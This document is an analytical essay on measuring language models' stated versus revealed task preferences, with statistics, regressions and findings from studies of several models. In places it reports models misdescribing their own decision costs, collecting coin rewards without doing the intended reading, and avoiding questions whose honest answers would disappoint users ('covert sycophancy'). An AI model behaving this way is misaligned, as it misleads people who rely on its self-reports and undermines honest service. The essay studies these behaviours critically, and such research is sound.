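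The coin results are also hard to interpret. After four letters, entry to the favourite room cost 20 coins and entry to the room with criticism cost 2, but each model had 200 coins and usually finished with most of them, so the fees rarely kept it out of a room. In the reward condition, the favourite room paid 2 coins and the criticism room paid 20, and some models went in and out of the criticism room to collect coins without reading anything. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they never told the models what coins were for. A model may have collected them because it assumed the goal was to get as many as possible, so the falling percentages don't show that its interest in the topics was weak.

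### Stated costs and the costs that decisions imply

The diagnosis experiment by Yamin and colleagues shows the direction of a disagreement as well as its size. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. Let p be the model's own probability that the illness is present, and suppose it treats a false alarm as costing c_FP, a missed case c_FN, and a deferral c_D. The expected costs are then

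diagnose: (1 − p) × c_FP

rule out: p × c_FN

defer: c_D

Yamin and colleagues assumed that a model is more likely to choose an action with a lower expected cost, and searched for the three costs that made each model's decisions most probable. The decisions determine only the ratios between the costs. Yamin and colleagues compared these ratios with the ones each model reported, both in general and for a specific case.

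Suppose p = 0.1, a false alarm costs 1, and a deferral costs 0.5. If the model reports that a missed case costs 10, ruling out the illness has an expected cost of 1.0 and diagnosing it 0.9, so the model should defer. If its decisions imply a cost of 3, ruling out the illness has an expected cost of only 0.3, so the model should rule it out. All four models overstated the cost of a missed case relative to their decisions. Someone who relied on the reports would expect the assistant to be more cautious than it is, at least about missed illnesses.

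The researchers then counted how often each set of costs gave the action that the model had actually taken.

| Model | Costs reported in general | Costs reported for the case | Costs fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

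The fitted costs have an advantage over the models' reports because the researchers appear to have tested them on the same decisions they had fitted them to. With so few costs to estimate, this probably explains only a little of the largest gaps, but a test on new cases would be better. Llama 4 Scout's report for the specific case predicted its decisions almost as well as the fitted costs did, though neither predicted them well. A low match between a model's reports and its decisions can therefore mean that the model misdescribes an orderly policy, as GPT-5 with minimal reasoning seems to, or that its policy is not very orderly.

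The fitted costs also changed with the prompt. Under the basic prompt, some models deferred nearly every time in some settings, which implies that deferral had almost no cost. When Yamin and colleagues added a probability to the prompt, the models made more diagnoses, the implied cost of deferral rose, and the fitted costs matched between 85% and 100% of decisions. A model's report could therefore agree with its decisions under one prompt but not the other.

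Instructions worked better here than with the 16 values. When the prompt specified the costs, the implied ratios usually moved in the right direction, though they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. Three numbers are easier to apply than a list of 16 values, and the researchers scored the decisions by the same rule they asked the model to use.

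### Correcting for unreliability

Noise in either set of scores lowers the correlation between them. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

r_corrected = r_observed / √(reliability_stated × reliability_revealed)

If the observed correlation is 0.30, and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5,

r_corrected = 0.30 / √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.47

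With those reliabilities, the measured correlation would be only 0.63 even if the underlying preferences agreed perfectly. An observed correlation of 0.30 is therefore about half of what perfect agreement would produce.

The correction can greatly change how one reads a weak result. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026) found that, in five small models, the values inferred from short answers correlated only weakly with those inferred from long ones. But two different kinds of long answer correlated about as weakly with each other, so the low agreement between short and long answers may have nothing to do with length.

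The correction can't turn a negative correlation into a positive one. Chiu and colleagues measured the consistency of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rankings with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. Alpha was 0.550 across the five wordings of the stated question and 0.762 across five contexts for the dilemmas. Using these values as reliabilities changes the correlation from −0.318 to −0.49.

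That probably corrects too much, because the alphas describe agreement between single wordings or contexts, while each final ranking pools several. Under the general form of the Spearman-Brown formula, pooling k measurements with reliability a gives a reliability of

ka / [1 + (k − 1)a]

For k = 5 this comes to 0.86 and 0.94, and the corrected correlation is −0.35. Noise of this kind hardly explains the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One alpha measures consistency across wordings and the other across situations, so comparing them doesn't establish that the revealed ranking is more reliable.

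The formula assumes that the errors in the two sets of scores are unrelated. If a researcher always lists the options in the same order when asking for both reports and choices, position bias pushes both sets of scores in the same direction and raises their correlation. Dividing by the reliabilities then inflates it further. A corrected value above 1 suggests that the errors are correlated or that the estimated reliabilities are too low, though with few options it can also happen by chance.

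The correction also widens the uncertainty. With 16 options, an observed correlation of 0.30 is compatible with true values from about −0.23 to 0.69. Dividing both ends by 0.63 gives a range from −0.36 to above 1. With so few options, a researcher learns more by adding options than by correcting the correlation.

Which reliability to use depends on the claim, for the same reason that Hung's results changed with what counted as error. If the claim is about what the model prefers regardless of question format, the reliability must be estimated across several formats, and it will usually be much lower. A lower reliability raises the corrected correlation, but also makes it depend more on an estimate that nobody has measured well.

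### What one coefficient hides

A single coefficient doesn't show which options the model treats differently in the two conditions. If two rankings of 16 values are identical except that Privacy moves from 14th place to first, pushing 13 values down one place each, the correlation is 0.73. It would be about the same if every value were three or four places off. A developer would have one problem to investigate in the first case, whereas in the second the whole stated ranking would be only roughly right. Listing the options with the largest rank differences, along with the uncertainty of each difference, would distinguish these cases.

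A correlation also doesn't show the direction of a mismatch. Swapping the stated and revealed rankings leaves it unchanged, yet a model that ranks privacy low when asked but protects it in practice is less worrying than one that does the reverse. Overstating every value by the same factor doesn't lower a Pearson correlation either, as with the shoppers who said they would pay double. If a model reported every cost ratio at three times what its decisions imply, many predictions based on its reports would still be wrong.

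Finally, the coefficient depends on how widely the options differ. Suppose each revealed score equals the stated score plus an unrelated difference with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is 0.45 if the stated scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.71 if it is 1, and 0.95 if it is 3, even though the typical disagreement about an option is the same in all three cases.

The 16 values cover a narrow range in this sense because Chiu and colleagues took them from principles that developers want their models to follow. Four additional values that no developer wants, such as cruelty, would probably come last in both rankings. For GPT-4o, that would raise the correlation from −0.12 to about 0.42 without changing the order of the original 16 in either ranking. Mixing harmless and harmful tasks in a pool can raise the correlation in the same way.

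## Which task features predict the choices

To find out what makes a model more likely to pick a task, researchers label each task with features such as difficulty or harmfulness, then relate those features to the preference scores. When there are hundreds or thousands of tasks, they usually have a language model do the labeling.

Researchers can correlate each feature with the scores separately, estimate the effects of all the features together, or write new tasks that differ in only one feature. These methods can disagree about the same model because features tend to occur together. For example, difficult tasks are often also useful, and harmful requests may also be rude.

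### One feature at a time

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic correlated each feature with the scores separately. Of its 3,600 synthetic tasks, 3,170 imitate common real-world requests, such as coding, writing and analysis. The other 430 are less typical, and include harmful requests and tasks that let the model explore a subject of its choice. A judge model rated every task on seven dimensions, including harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, urgency and agency (roughly, how much freedom the task gives the model). On the difficulty scale, 0 is a lookup with a one-word answer and 10 is research-level work.

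Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty predicted the scores best. Of the Claude models compared, Mythos Preview had the highest correlation with difficulty and was the only one with a significant positive correlation with agency. The correlation with difficulty also seemed to rise with the models' capability.

"Difficulty" may be too narrow a name for what the model favours. The judge's difficulty scores correlated at 0.83 with its complexity scores and at 0.76 with its novelty scores, so largely the same tasks score high on all three. Reporting a separate correlation for each would come close to reporting one finding three times. Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones, which seems right.

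The size of a correlation also depends on how common the feature is. Suppose harmful tasks score 400 Elo points lower than harmless ones, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 150. If half the pool is harmful, harmfulness correlates with the scores at −0.80. If only one task in fifty is harmful, the same 400-point gap gives a correlation of −0.35. One feature may therefore predict preferences better than another because the researchers chose tasks that vary more in it.

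Features can also come from inside the model instead of from a judge. Anthropic projected its readings of the model's internal emotion representations onto arousal (how activated an emotion is) and valence (how pleasant it is). In all four models it examined, arousal correlated with the task scores at between 0.35 and 0.43, while the correlations for valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. The models' favoured tasks therefore go with signs of engagement, but not consistently with signs of pleasantness. Internal readings avoid the judge's mistakes, but it is still hard to separate the effects of features that occur together. For example, a demanding request from someone in trouble may well raise arousal, but the task is also difficult, urgent and helpful.

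### When one feature stands in for another

In a hypothetical set of 32 tasks, 16 are difficult and 16 are easy. Twelve of the difficult tasks are helpful, such as finding a fault in a hospital's scheduling software, and four are not, such as solving a puzzle when nobody needs the answer. Four of the easy tasks are helpful and twelve are not. The model in this example cares only about helpfulness, so every helpful task scores 200 Elo points and every other task scores 0.

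The difficult tasks then average 150 points and the easy ones 50, and difficulty correlates with the scores at 0.5. Anyone who looked at difficulty alone would conclude that the model likes a challenge. But among the helpful tasks, the difficult and easy ones all score 200, and among the unhelpful ones they all score 0. A regression that includes both features makes this comparison across all the tasks at once:

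score = 0 + 0 × difficult + 200 × helpful

The regression can separate difficulty from helpfulness only because four easy tasks help someone and four difficult ones don't. Without these eight exceptions, the two features would have identical values for every task, and giving all 200 points to difficulty would fit just as well. With only one or two exceptions, the result would depend on whatever else was unusual about those tasks.

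Claude Mythos Preview's apparent preference for difficult tasks could in principle reflect a preference for helpful ones, since helpfulness also predicted its choices. A joint regression on the judge's existing scores could check this with little extra work, but it could hide a real preference for difficulty if the model likes difficult work partly because it is useful.

### Estimating the features together

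Wang and colleagues first compared whole categories of question. Nearly every model chose "leisure" questions most often, followed by requests to explain a concept and to troubleshoot a problem. Requests for recommendations and for ethical judgements scored low for all 20 models. Among the work assignments, professional, scientific and technical jobs scored highest, while real estate, retail and finance scored below average.

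Categories like these combine several features. To make the leisure questions, the researchers let models write whatever they liked, then had Llama 3.3 70B write a Quora-style question that each piece might answer. These questions tend to be abstract and reflective, and they are the only ones in the set that a model wrote. The models may favour the kind of thing they write when given a free choice, abstract topics in general, or something in the phrasing.

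For a closer look, Wang and colleagues had the 20 models label 514 questions on 15 features, with 48 levels between them. "Helpfulness ceiling", for example, is how helpful the best answer could be, and its levels are low, medium and high. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which a question's score is the sum of its feature effects, so that leaving position bias aside,

ln[P(i over j) / P(j over i)] = Σ γ_k (x_ik − x_jk)

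Here x_ik is 1 if question i has feature level k and 0 otherwise, and γ_k is the estimated effect of that level compared with the feature's reference level, such as "low" or "none", with the other features held constant. The table gives four of the effects pooled across the 20 models, converted into the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over an otherwise identical question at the reference level.

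| Feature | Effect (Elo points) | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| High helpfulness ceiling | +204 | 76% |
| High risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| Honest answer likely to be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscenity | −463 | 7% |

Models also favoured well-written questions, distressed askers and, to a lesser degree, askers who seemed sophisticated. The formula adds these effects together, so the table can predict choices between questions that differ in several ways. For example, a person might ask whether to spend a fifth year on a novel that every publisher has rejected. If the question has a high helpfulness ceiling and an unwelcome honest answer, its score is 204 − 310 = −106 relative to a question that is low on both, and a model would pick it about 35% of the time. The real effects may not be additive. An unwelcome honest answer might count against a question less when the answer could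 do a lot of good, and this version of the formula has no term for that.

### How far to trust the four effects

Wang and colleagues drew their Quora questions from a pool they had already screened for harm, so the −120 for harm compares riskier and safer questions among those that passed. This may explain why the effect looks small even though harmful requests came last in Anthropic's rankings. A pool that included requests for sabotage would probably give a much larger figure.

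Obscenity has the largest effect, but the estimate comes from the least data. The annotators chose "none" for 94% of the obscenity labels, which leaves the equivalent of about 30 questions with mild or explicit obscenity. If those questions were also unusually silly or hostile in ways that the other 14 features miss, the obscenity coefficient would include the effects of that silliness or hostility.

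Wang and colleagues expected this kind of thin coverage and wrote 260 synthetic questions to fill the gaps, but none of these questions seem to have been included in the final analysis. It covers the 514 questions that appeared in at least one comparison, of which 494 came from Quora and 20 were the leisure questions. The joint estimates therefore depend on whatever exceptions Quora users happened to write.

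"Other features held constant" also covers only the 15 features in the model, out of an original list of 22. The seven dropped features include topic, effort, sensitivity and the pressure to hedge. The researchers rejected features whose labels were too scattered or too concentrated, or that overlapped strongly with others. Leaving out an overlapping feature makes the remaining estimates steadier, but the estimate for the feature that stays in then includes the effect of the one left out. Some of the −310 for unwelcome truths could therefore reflect a dislike of sensitive subjects, or of questions that call for a lot of hedging. Wang and colleagues acknowledge more generally that features correlated with their labels may be driving the preferences they found.

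They call the aversion to unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy", meaning that models no longer flatter users so openly but avoid questions where an honest answer would disappoint the user. The aversion appears in all 20 models and is probably real in some form. I'm less convinced by their claim that the model avoids "saying anything at all" in such cases, because in the experiment it could always answer a second question instead. Someone who would rather discuss gardening than a friend's failing marriage may still be honest when the friend asks about the marriage, and a model given only one question could be honest too.

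### Errors in the labels

The accuracy of the feature effects depends on the quality of the labels, which came from 20 annotator models. Their average agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was highest for cultural specificity and obscenity, both at 0.82, and lowest for whether a question is ambiguous, at 0.30. Unwelcome truth and risk of harm were both at 0.57, and helpfulness ceiling was at 0.42. Alpha's correction for chance matters most when one label is much more common than the others. For obscenity, pairs of annotators gave the same label 97% of the time, but random labels in the same proportions would have matched about 88% of the time.

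One might expect random labelling errors only to make effects look smaller. In a joint regression they also move effects from one feature to another. Return to the 32 tasks, where the model cares only about helpfulness, and suppose the judge gets helpfulness wrong for a quarter of the tasks of each kind but always gets difficulty right. The average scores then look like this:

| | Labelled helpful | Labelled unhelpful |
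|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 180 | 100 |
| Easy | 100 | 20 |

The best-fitting regression is now

score = 20 + 80 × difficult + 80 × helpful

The estimated effect of helpfulness has dropped from 200 points to 80, and difficulty also has an estimated effect of 80, even though it doesn't influence the model's choices at all. The regression has only a rough measure of helpfulness, so it can't fully adjust for it, and difficulty supplies some of the missing information. Adding more tasks wouldn't help, because their helpfulness would be measured just as roughly.

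An error rate of one in four is plausible. Two judges choosing between two options, each making independent mistakes at that rate, would agree 62.5% of the time. The annotators agreed on helpfulness ceiling 61% of the time, though they had three levels. The +204 for helpfulness may therefore be too low. Some of the −463 for obscenity, which the annotators labelled much more reliably, could be due to harmfulness.

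Averaging over annotators reduces this kind of error. Wang and colleagues ran the analysis once with consensus labels (the most common label among the 20 models) and once with each model's own labels, which they use for their main results. One reason to use the model's own labels is that a choice should depend on how the chooser sees the question. But the label and the choice then come from the same source. A model inclined to avoid a question for some unrelated reason may also be more likely to label it risky, and this would appear in the regression as an aversion to risk.

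The effects from the two versions correlated at 0.64 across all models and feature levels. Both versions used the same model choices, so the disagreement comes entirely from the labels. Helpfulness, question quality and sophisticated askers were at the top in both versions, and unwelcome truths, obscenity and harm were at the bottom, so the general pattern is fairly trustworthy. Comparisons between models are less reliable. Much of the 0.64 must come from large differences between features, such as obscenity and grammar, that almost any set of labels would show. The correlation across models for a single feature could be much lower.

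The two sets of effects differed most for obscenity and unwelcome truths. Wang and colleagues think this strengthens their case, because a model's aversion is strong when the model itself detects the property, even if others don't. Different thresholds for a "high" rating could produce the same result. If one model applies "high" only to brutal truths and another applies it to mildly awkward ones, the first will show a larger effect even if their aversion to each question is the same. Refitting the effects using only questions where nearly all annotators agree would help decide between these explanations.

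### Holding length fixed in the tedium experiment

The 15 question features don't include answer length, so the Quora results can't rule out that models were partly choosing how much to write. The job experiment varied length deliberately, using short and long versions of a job. Wang and colleagues used three tedious jobs (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words) and three creative ones (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Each model made 150 choices per type of job.

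It wouldn't be enough to compare jobs with the same number of items, because a metaphor takes more words than a Roman numeral. The researchers instead fitted a curve for each type of job,

P(shorter) = σ(a + b log₂ T)

where σ converts log-odds into a probability and T is the average number of tokens the shorter version takes, including any written reasoning. They averaged each curve over the same range of lengths and subtracted the creative average from the tedious one. If a model picks the shorter version 70% of the time for tedious jobs and 45% of the time for creative jobs of equal length, its tedium aversion is 0.25. A model that simply wanted to write less would score about zero, because it would pick the shorter version equally often for both.

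More capable models were more averse to tedious jobs. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 (not significant) among the nine that don't. In the models without reasoning, the trend came mainly from more capable models choosing shorter tedious jobs. In the reasoning models, the more capable ones also chose longer creative jobs, which is hard to explain as saving effort.

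The design controls for length, but all of the tedious jobs have answers that can be checked and none of the creative ones do. A model converting 160 temperatures could get any of them wrong, whereas a metaphor can't be marked incorrect. A model that avoids risking mistakes would therefore show the same gap as one that avoids boredom. Adding a dull job with no right answers, such as rating 80 nearly identical sentences for pleasantness, would distinguish these two explanations.

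### Changing one feature of a task

Anthropic ran a similar small-scale test with Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown a preference for tasks that involve inventing languages. The preference was just as strong when the researchers changed the subject to new kinds of music, mathematics or ecology, but much weaker when they reduced the language task to a simple vocabulary list. The subject apparently mattered less than the complexity and novelty.

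Anthropic made this approach systematic in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It wrote families of tasks that differ in only one dimension, such as difficulty, harm or the warmth of the user's tone. The model chose between each version and a fixed set of reference tasks. The "preference slope" is the average change in win rate per one-unit step along the dimension.

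Aversion to harm was the largest effect that held across the models. Claude Mythos 5 had the steepest positive slope for difficulty, just ahead of Claude Mythos Preview. This makes it less likely that Mythos Preview's earlier correlation with difficulty was only a by-product of helpfulness, as in the example with 32 tasks. The full curves show that every model's win rate rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell for the hardest tasks. Win rates followed the same pattern for warmth, with models avoiding both insulting and excessively flattering requests. Neither the slopes nor the correlations can show this pattern. If a model's win rate is 40% at both extremes of tone and 60% in the middle, its slope is zero, the same as for a model whose choices don't depend on tone.

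Slopes in win rate also shrink near the ends of the scale. A gain of 200 Elo points raises a task's win rate from 50% to 76% against an equally popular reference, but only from 95% to about 98% against a much less popular one. A dimension could therefore look unimportant because its tasks already won most of their comparisons. Converting the win rates to log-odds before fitting the slopes would avoid this.

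Anthropic used the same design in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Mythos 5.1 also preferred less harmful tasks. The more "generative" a task was, meaning that it called for invention instead of recall, the more Mythos 5.1 preferred it, all the way to the top of the scale. It slightly preferred harder tasks, but avoided the hardest ones more than Mythos 5 did. The evaluation also measured two kinds of agency separately. Like Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 preferred tasks that let it shape the result, and it slightly preferred tasks that let it choose its own method even when the result was fixed.

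Mythos 5.1's clearest difference from Mythos 5 was a stronger preference for high-stakes tasks, similar to that of Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic also ran a tournament of 3,640 tasks, in which Mythos 5.1's top 20 included urgent personal requests and work with a deadline. Urgent requests are usually helpful ones too, so the tournament alone couldn't show that the stakes attracted the model, but the task families make that explanation more credible.

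How credible the results are depends on whether the versions in each family differ on only one dimension. It is hard to make a task more difficult without also making it longer or more complex, as the correlation of 0.83 between difficulty and complexity suggests. A judge could score every version on all the dimensions, and the researchers could then discard the families in which more than one dimension changed.

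## Using residuals to separate preference from task features

Suppose a researcher has stated and revealed scores for the same hundred tasks, and the two sets correlate at 0.80. Some or all of that correlation may come from harmful tasks that score low on both. Residuals offer two ways to check. The researcher can regress each set of scores on harmlessness and see whether the residuals still correlate, or she can predict the revealed scores from the stated ones and look for a pattern in the tasks with large residuals.

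Harmlessness is the obvious feature to start with. *Some promising research directions in AI welfare*, an essay on the research interests of Eleos AI Research, credits Dillon Plunkett with the "HHH-dominance hypothesis". HHH stands for helpful, harmless and honest, the main qualities that developers train assistants to have. After this training, a model may strongly prefer helpful and harmless tasks, while its other preferences are "rounding errors" by comparison. That would explain why studies of task preferences find so much noise. It would also mean that a high correlation between stated and revealed preferences over a mixed pool of tasks almost entirely reflects preferences about harm and helpfulness.

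### Taking a feature out of both scores

Let s_i be the stated score of task i, c_i its revealed score (c for choice) and h_i its harmlessness. The researcher fits two regressions:

s_i = a₁ + b₁h_i + e_i

c_i = a₂ + b₂h_i + u_i

The residual e_i is the part of the report that harmlessness doesn't predict, and u_i is the corresponding part of the choice. The correlation between e and u is the partial correlation of reports and choices, given harmlessness.

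We can add made-up reports to the four tasks from the first regression example. For both sets of scores, the best prediction from harm is again 4 for a harmless task and 0 for a harmful one.

| Task | Stated | Revealed | Stated residual | Revealed residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem | 3 | 5 | −1 | +1 |
| Sort a list | 5 | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Draft a scam email | −1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Write a computer virus | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

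The partial correlation between stated and revealed preferences, controlling for harmfulness, is −1, even though the plain correlation is 0.6. Between two equally harmful tasks, this model always picks the one with the lower stated preference.

With one feature, the researcher can get the partial correlation from the three plain correlations without fitting anything:

r_sc·h = (r_sc − r_sh r_ch) / √[(1 − r_sh²)(1 − r_ch²)]

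To see why, rescale all three variables to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The regression slopes then equal the correlations, so the residuals are s − r_sh h and c − r_ch h. Their average product is r_sc − r_sh r_ch, and their variances are 1 − r_sh² and 1 − r_ch². Dividing the average product by the square root of the two variances multiplied together gives the formula.

Now suppose that both sets of scores in the hundred-task example correlate at 0.85 with harmlessness:

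r_sc·h = (0.80 − 0.85 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.0775 / 0.2775 ≈ 0.28

Harmlessness alone would produce a correlation of 0.72, which leaves only 0.08 of the 0.80. Harmlessness accounts for 72% of the variance in each set of scores, so at most 0.28 could have been left. The ratio of the remainder to this maximum also rounds to 0.28, by coincidence.

The plain correlation of 0.80 means that the model's reports alone predict 64% of the variance in its choices, which is useful to a developer who knows nothing else about the tasks. But harmlessness alone predicts 72%, and the two together predict 74%. A developer who already has a harm label for each task can therefore explain only two percentage points more of the variance by asking the model what it prefers.

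In this example, both sets of scores correlate at 0.85 with harmlessness, so their plain correlation with each other must be at least 0.445, which occurs when the residuals are perfectly negatively correlated. Small differences in the plain correlation therefore correspond to large differences in the partial correlation. A plain correlation of 0.90 would have given a partial correlation of 0.64, and one of 0.70 would have given −0.08.

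Sampling error also limits what a researcher can conclude. With 100 tasks, a partial correlation of 0.28 is compatible with true values from about 0.09 to 0.45. With 30 tasks, the range is −0.10 to 0.59, so the researcher couldn't tell whether reports help to predict choices once harmlessness is taken into account.

### Comparing tasks within groups

If the harm label is only yes or no, a regression isn't necessary. The prediction for each task is its group's average, so the residuals are differences from that average, and the partial correlation measures agreement within the groups. Calculating separate correlations for the harmless and harmful tasks is often more informative, because the partial correlation combines the two. For example, if reports and choices correlated at 0.5 among the harmless tasks and −0.5 among the harmful ones, and the groups had equal sizes and spreads, the partial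 correlation would be zero.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) removes group differences in a similar way. A language model can continue the user's side of a conversation as well as its own. For pairs of one harmful and one harmless task, the study measures how far a model leans towards the harmless task when it predicts the user's turn, then asks the assistant which task it would prefer to perform. Pairing each of ten harmful tasks with each of ten harmless ones gives 100 pairs, and the study covers six models. Before pooling the models' results, it rescales both measures within each model to the same mean and standard deviation. Otherwise, a model that leaned unusually far from harm on both measures would alone raise the correlation between them.

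After this step, the two measures correlated at 0.46 across the 600 pairs. When the study averaged each harmful task over its ten harmless partners, the correlation rose to 0.62, as expected if averaging removes noise. Every pair contains one harmful and one harmless task, so the harmful/harmless label can't explain these correlations. The degree of harm still could, because a model may show the strongest aversion to the most harmful requests on both measures. A partial correlation using a harm rating for each request could test this, but only roughly, with just ten harmful tasks per model. The second measure is also a prediction about a user, so the agreement doesn't show that reports match the assistant's own choices.

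Researchers can also control for a task feature when they build the task pool. Kumar and colleagues started with 30 creative requests that people had written for an existing collection and 30 tedious ones made from templates. Each task appears with several beneficiaries, so its tedium can't be mistaken for an effect of who benefits. A study of stated and revealed preferences could use the same kind of pool and compare reports with choices among only the 30 creative tasks. It would then rely less on a regression to adjust for tedium correctly, but it would have fewer tasks.

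### When removing a feature makes no difference

The partial correlation equals the plain one if the feature is unrelated to both sets of scores, or if the feature doesn't vary, since there is then nothing to remove. For example, if all the tasks are equally harmless, the plain correlation shows whether reports predict choices beyond what harmlessness explains. Removing a feature also leaves a perfect correlation unchanged, as long as some variation remains in the scores.

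Taking out a feature can even make the agreement look stronger. Suppose the choices correlate at 0.85 with harmlessness, the reports don't correlate with it at all, and reports and choices correlate at 0.30. The partial correlation is then

0.30 / √(1 − 0.85²) ≈ 0.57

Here, harm caused variation in the choices that the reports couldn't predict, which hid how well the reports predicted the rest of the variation. The method doesn't guarantee that the partial correlation will be lower than the plain one, so a drop is a finding about the model and the task pool.

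With several features, the researcher regresses each set of scores on all of them together and correlates the residuals. Strong overlap between features, such as difficulty and complexity, hardly affects this partial correlation. A regression can shift weight between overlapping features, as *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) notes in its study of models' choices between names and between numbers, but the residuals depend only on the combined prediction, which stays much the same. The overlap does matter when the researcher wants to know which feature explains a gap between reports and choices.

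No regression can separate a model's report from a feature that always accompanies it. In Tagliabue and Dung's virtual rooms, for example, the only letters meant to appeal to a model were those on topics it had named. The two variables therefore have the same value for every letter, and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

### Where choices depart from reports

A partial correlation measures how much agreement is left, but it doesn't identify the tasks on which reports and choices part ways. For that, the researcher regresses the revealed scores on the stated ones:

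c_i = a + b s_i + v_i

The residual v_i is positive if the model picks task i more readily than its report predicts, and negative if it picks the task less readily. The researcher can then check whether these residuals are related to a feature x, such as creativity:

r_vx = (r_cx − r_sc r_sx) / √(1 − r_sc²)

If reports and choices are perfectly correlated, the residuals are all zero and there is nothing left to explain. If they are uncorrelated, b is zero and the residuals are the revealed scores minus their average. Correlating the residuals with creativity then gives the same result as correlating the revealed scores with creativity.

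For the four tasks, the regression predicts each revealed score as 0.8 + 0.6 × stated. The residuals are +2.4 for the poem, −0.8 for the list, +0.8 for the scam email and −2.4 for the virus. The two prose-writing tasks average +1.6 and the other two average −1.6, so the model seems to choose prose more than its stated scores predict. The harmless tasks average +0.8 and the harmful ones −0.8, which might suggest that the model also avoids harm more than it reports.

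That conclusion would be wrong. The harmless tasks average 4 in both the reports and the choices, and the harmful ones average 0 in both, so the model treats harm the same way in each. The pattern appears because the slope is only 0.6, which leads the regression to predict an average choice score of 3.2 for the harmless tasks, below their actual average of 4. Whenever reports predict choices imperfectly, the regression pulls its predictions towards the overall average, so any feature that raises both sets of scores tends to correlate with the residuals.

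A researcher can detect this by reversing the regression to predict reports from choices. If the model really chooses prose tasks more than it reports liking them, those tasks should now have negative residuals, and they do, averaging −1.6. The harmless tasks average +0.8 again. Taken literally, the first regression would mean that the model chooses harmless tasks more than it reports liking them, and the second would mean the opposite. A simpler check is to put both sets of scores on the same scale and subtract the reports from the choices. In this example, the average difference is +2 for prose tasks and zero for harmless ones.

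The order of the steps matters as well. In the hundred-task example, with all the variables rescaled, regressing the residuals v on harmlessness gives a slope of 0.17. A joint regression on reports and harmlessness gives slopes of 0.28 for reports and 0.61 for harmlessness. The two-step slope for harmlessness is smaller because the first step attributes to reports all the variation that reports and harmlessness could both explain. The joint regression gives the right figure for comparing tasks that received the same report. Its slope for reports is also zero exactly when the partial correlation is zero, so one regression can serve both purposes.

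### What Eleos found in Claude Mythos Preview

Eleos examined Claude Mythos Preview before its release, and Anthropic published a summary of the findings in the model's system card. Eleos conducted 259 manual interviews with two intermediate snapshots of the model and also ran automated evaluations. The results on task preferences come from the automated evaluations, so 259 isn't their sample size.

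Claude Mythos Preview was largely consistent in reporting which tasks it preferred, but among nonharmful tasks, its reports "only weakly predict" which ones it chose to perform. Eleos also found a few weak but reliable patterns in how Mythos Preview's choices differed from its reports. The model tended to report preferring creative tasks and complex tasks, but didn't choose them over concrete tasks and simple ones.

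The summary has no correlation coefficients, task counts or prompts, and it doesn't explain how Eleos calculated the deviations. They could be residuals, differences between two scores, or comparisons of how often the model named creative tasks with how often it picked them. Anthropic corrected the findings in the card on April 8, 2026, a day after publication, to match the latest version of Eleos's report, so earlier copies of the card may describe them differently.

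Restricting the comparison to nonharmful tasks does much of what a partial correlation would do, because it stops the difference between harmful and harmless tasks from producing agreement between reports and choices. If the pool had included harmful tasks, the plain correlation might have been high for the same model, and a reader who saw only that figure would have expected the model's reports to predict its choices well. But nonharmful tasks still vary in other features. If both the reports and the choices favour helpful tasks, for example, even the weak relationship that Eleos found could partly reflect helpfulness.

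How weak a deviation looks depends heavily on the calculation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that creativity correlates at 0.5 with the reports and at zero with the choices, and that reports and choices correlate at 0.2. When the researcher predicts choices from reports, the residuals correlate with creativity at only

(0 − 0.2 × 0.5) / √(1 − 0.2²) ≈ −0.10

Predicting reports from choices gives a figure of 0.51. Rescaling the scores and subtracting the reports from the choices gives −0.40. All of these figures describe a model that clearly claims to like creative work but picks it no more often than other work. Predicting choices from poor reports will always make the reporting error look small, because the regression mostly ignores the reports. "Weak" in Eleos's summary therefore does not measure how far the model misreports its preferences.

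In another Eleos test, a model's report did match its behaviour. One snapshot mentioned, unprompted, that it produced "corporate positivity-speak" reluctantly, so Eleos built automated evaluations to test this. Claude Mythos Preview wrote such text without protest when instructed to. When told that the user didn't care whether the tasks got done, it declined many of them, but it didn't decline other mundane tasks in this way. An ordinary instruction can apparently hide a dislike that the model reports accurately, so a weak relationship between reports and choices may depend partly on how free the model is to choose.

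### The conflict with Anthropic's own results

Anthropic's preference tests seem to contradict Eleos on complex tasks. Claude Mythos Preview favoured complex tasks in Anthropic's tournament, and its explanations matched its picks. It described being drawn to philosophical and multidisciplinary work, and often dismissed practical tasks as redundant or as having obvious solutions. Anthropic also found a component of the model's internal activity that responds to intellectual tasks with many parts. The strength of this response had a correlation of 0.47 with the tasks' preference scores.

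That figure is for a pool that includes harmful requests, and a request to sabotage a colleague may well activate the component less than a request to invent a language. Harmlessness could therefore explain some of the correlation, but probably not all of it. If harmlessness correlated at 0.5 with the preference scores and at 0.3 with the component, the partial correlation would still be 0.39. The model's positive slope for difficulty in Anthropic's later task families also suggests that harmlessness doesn't explain all of it.

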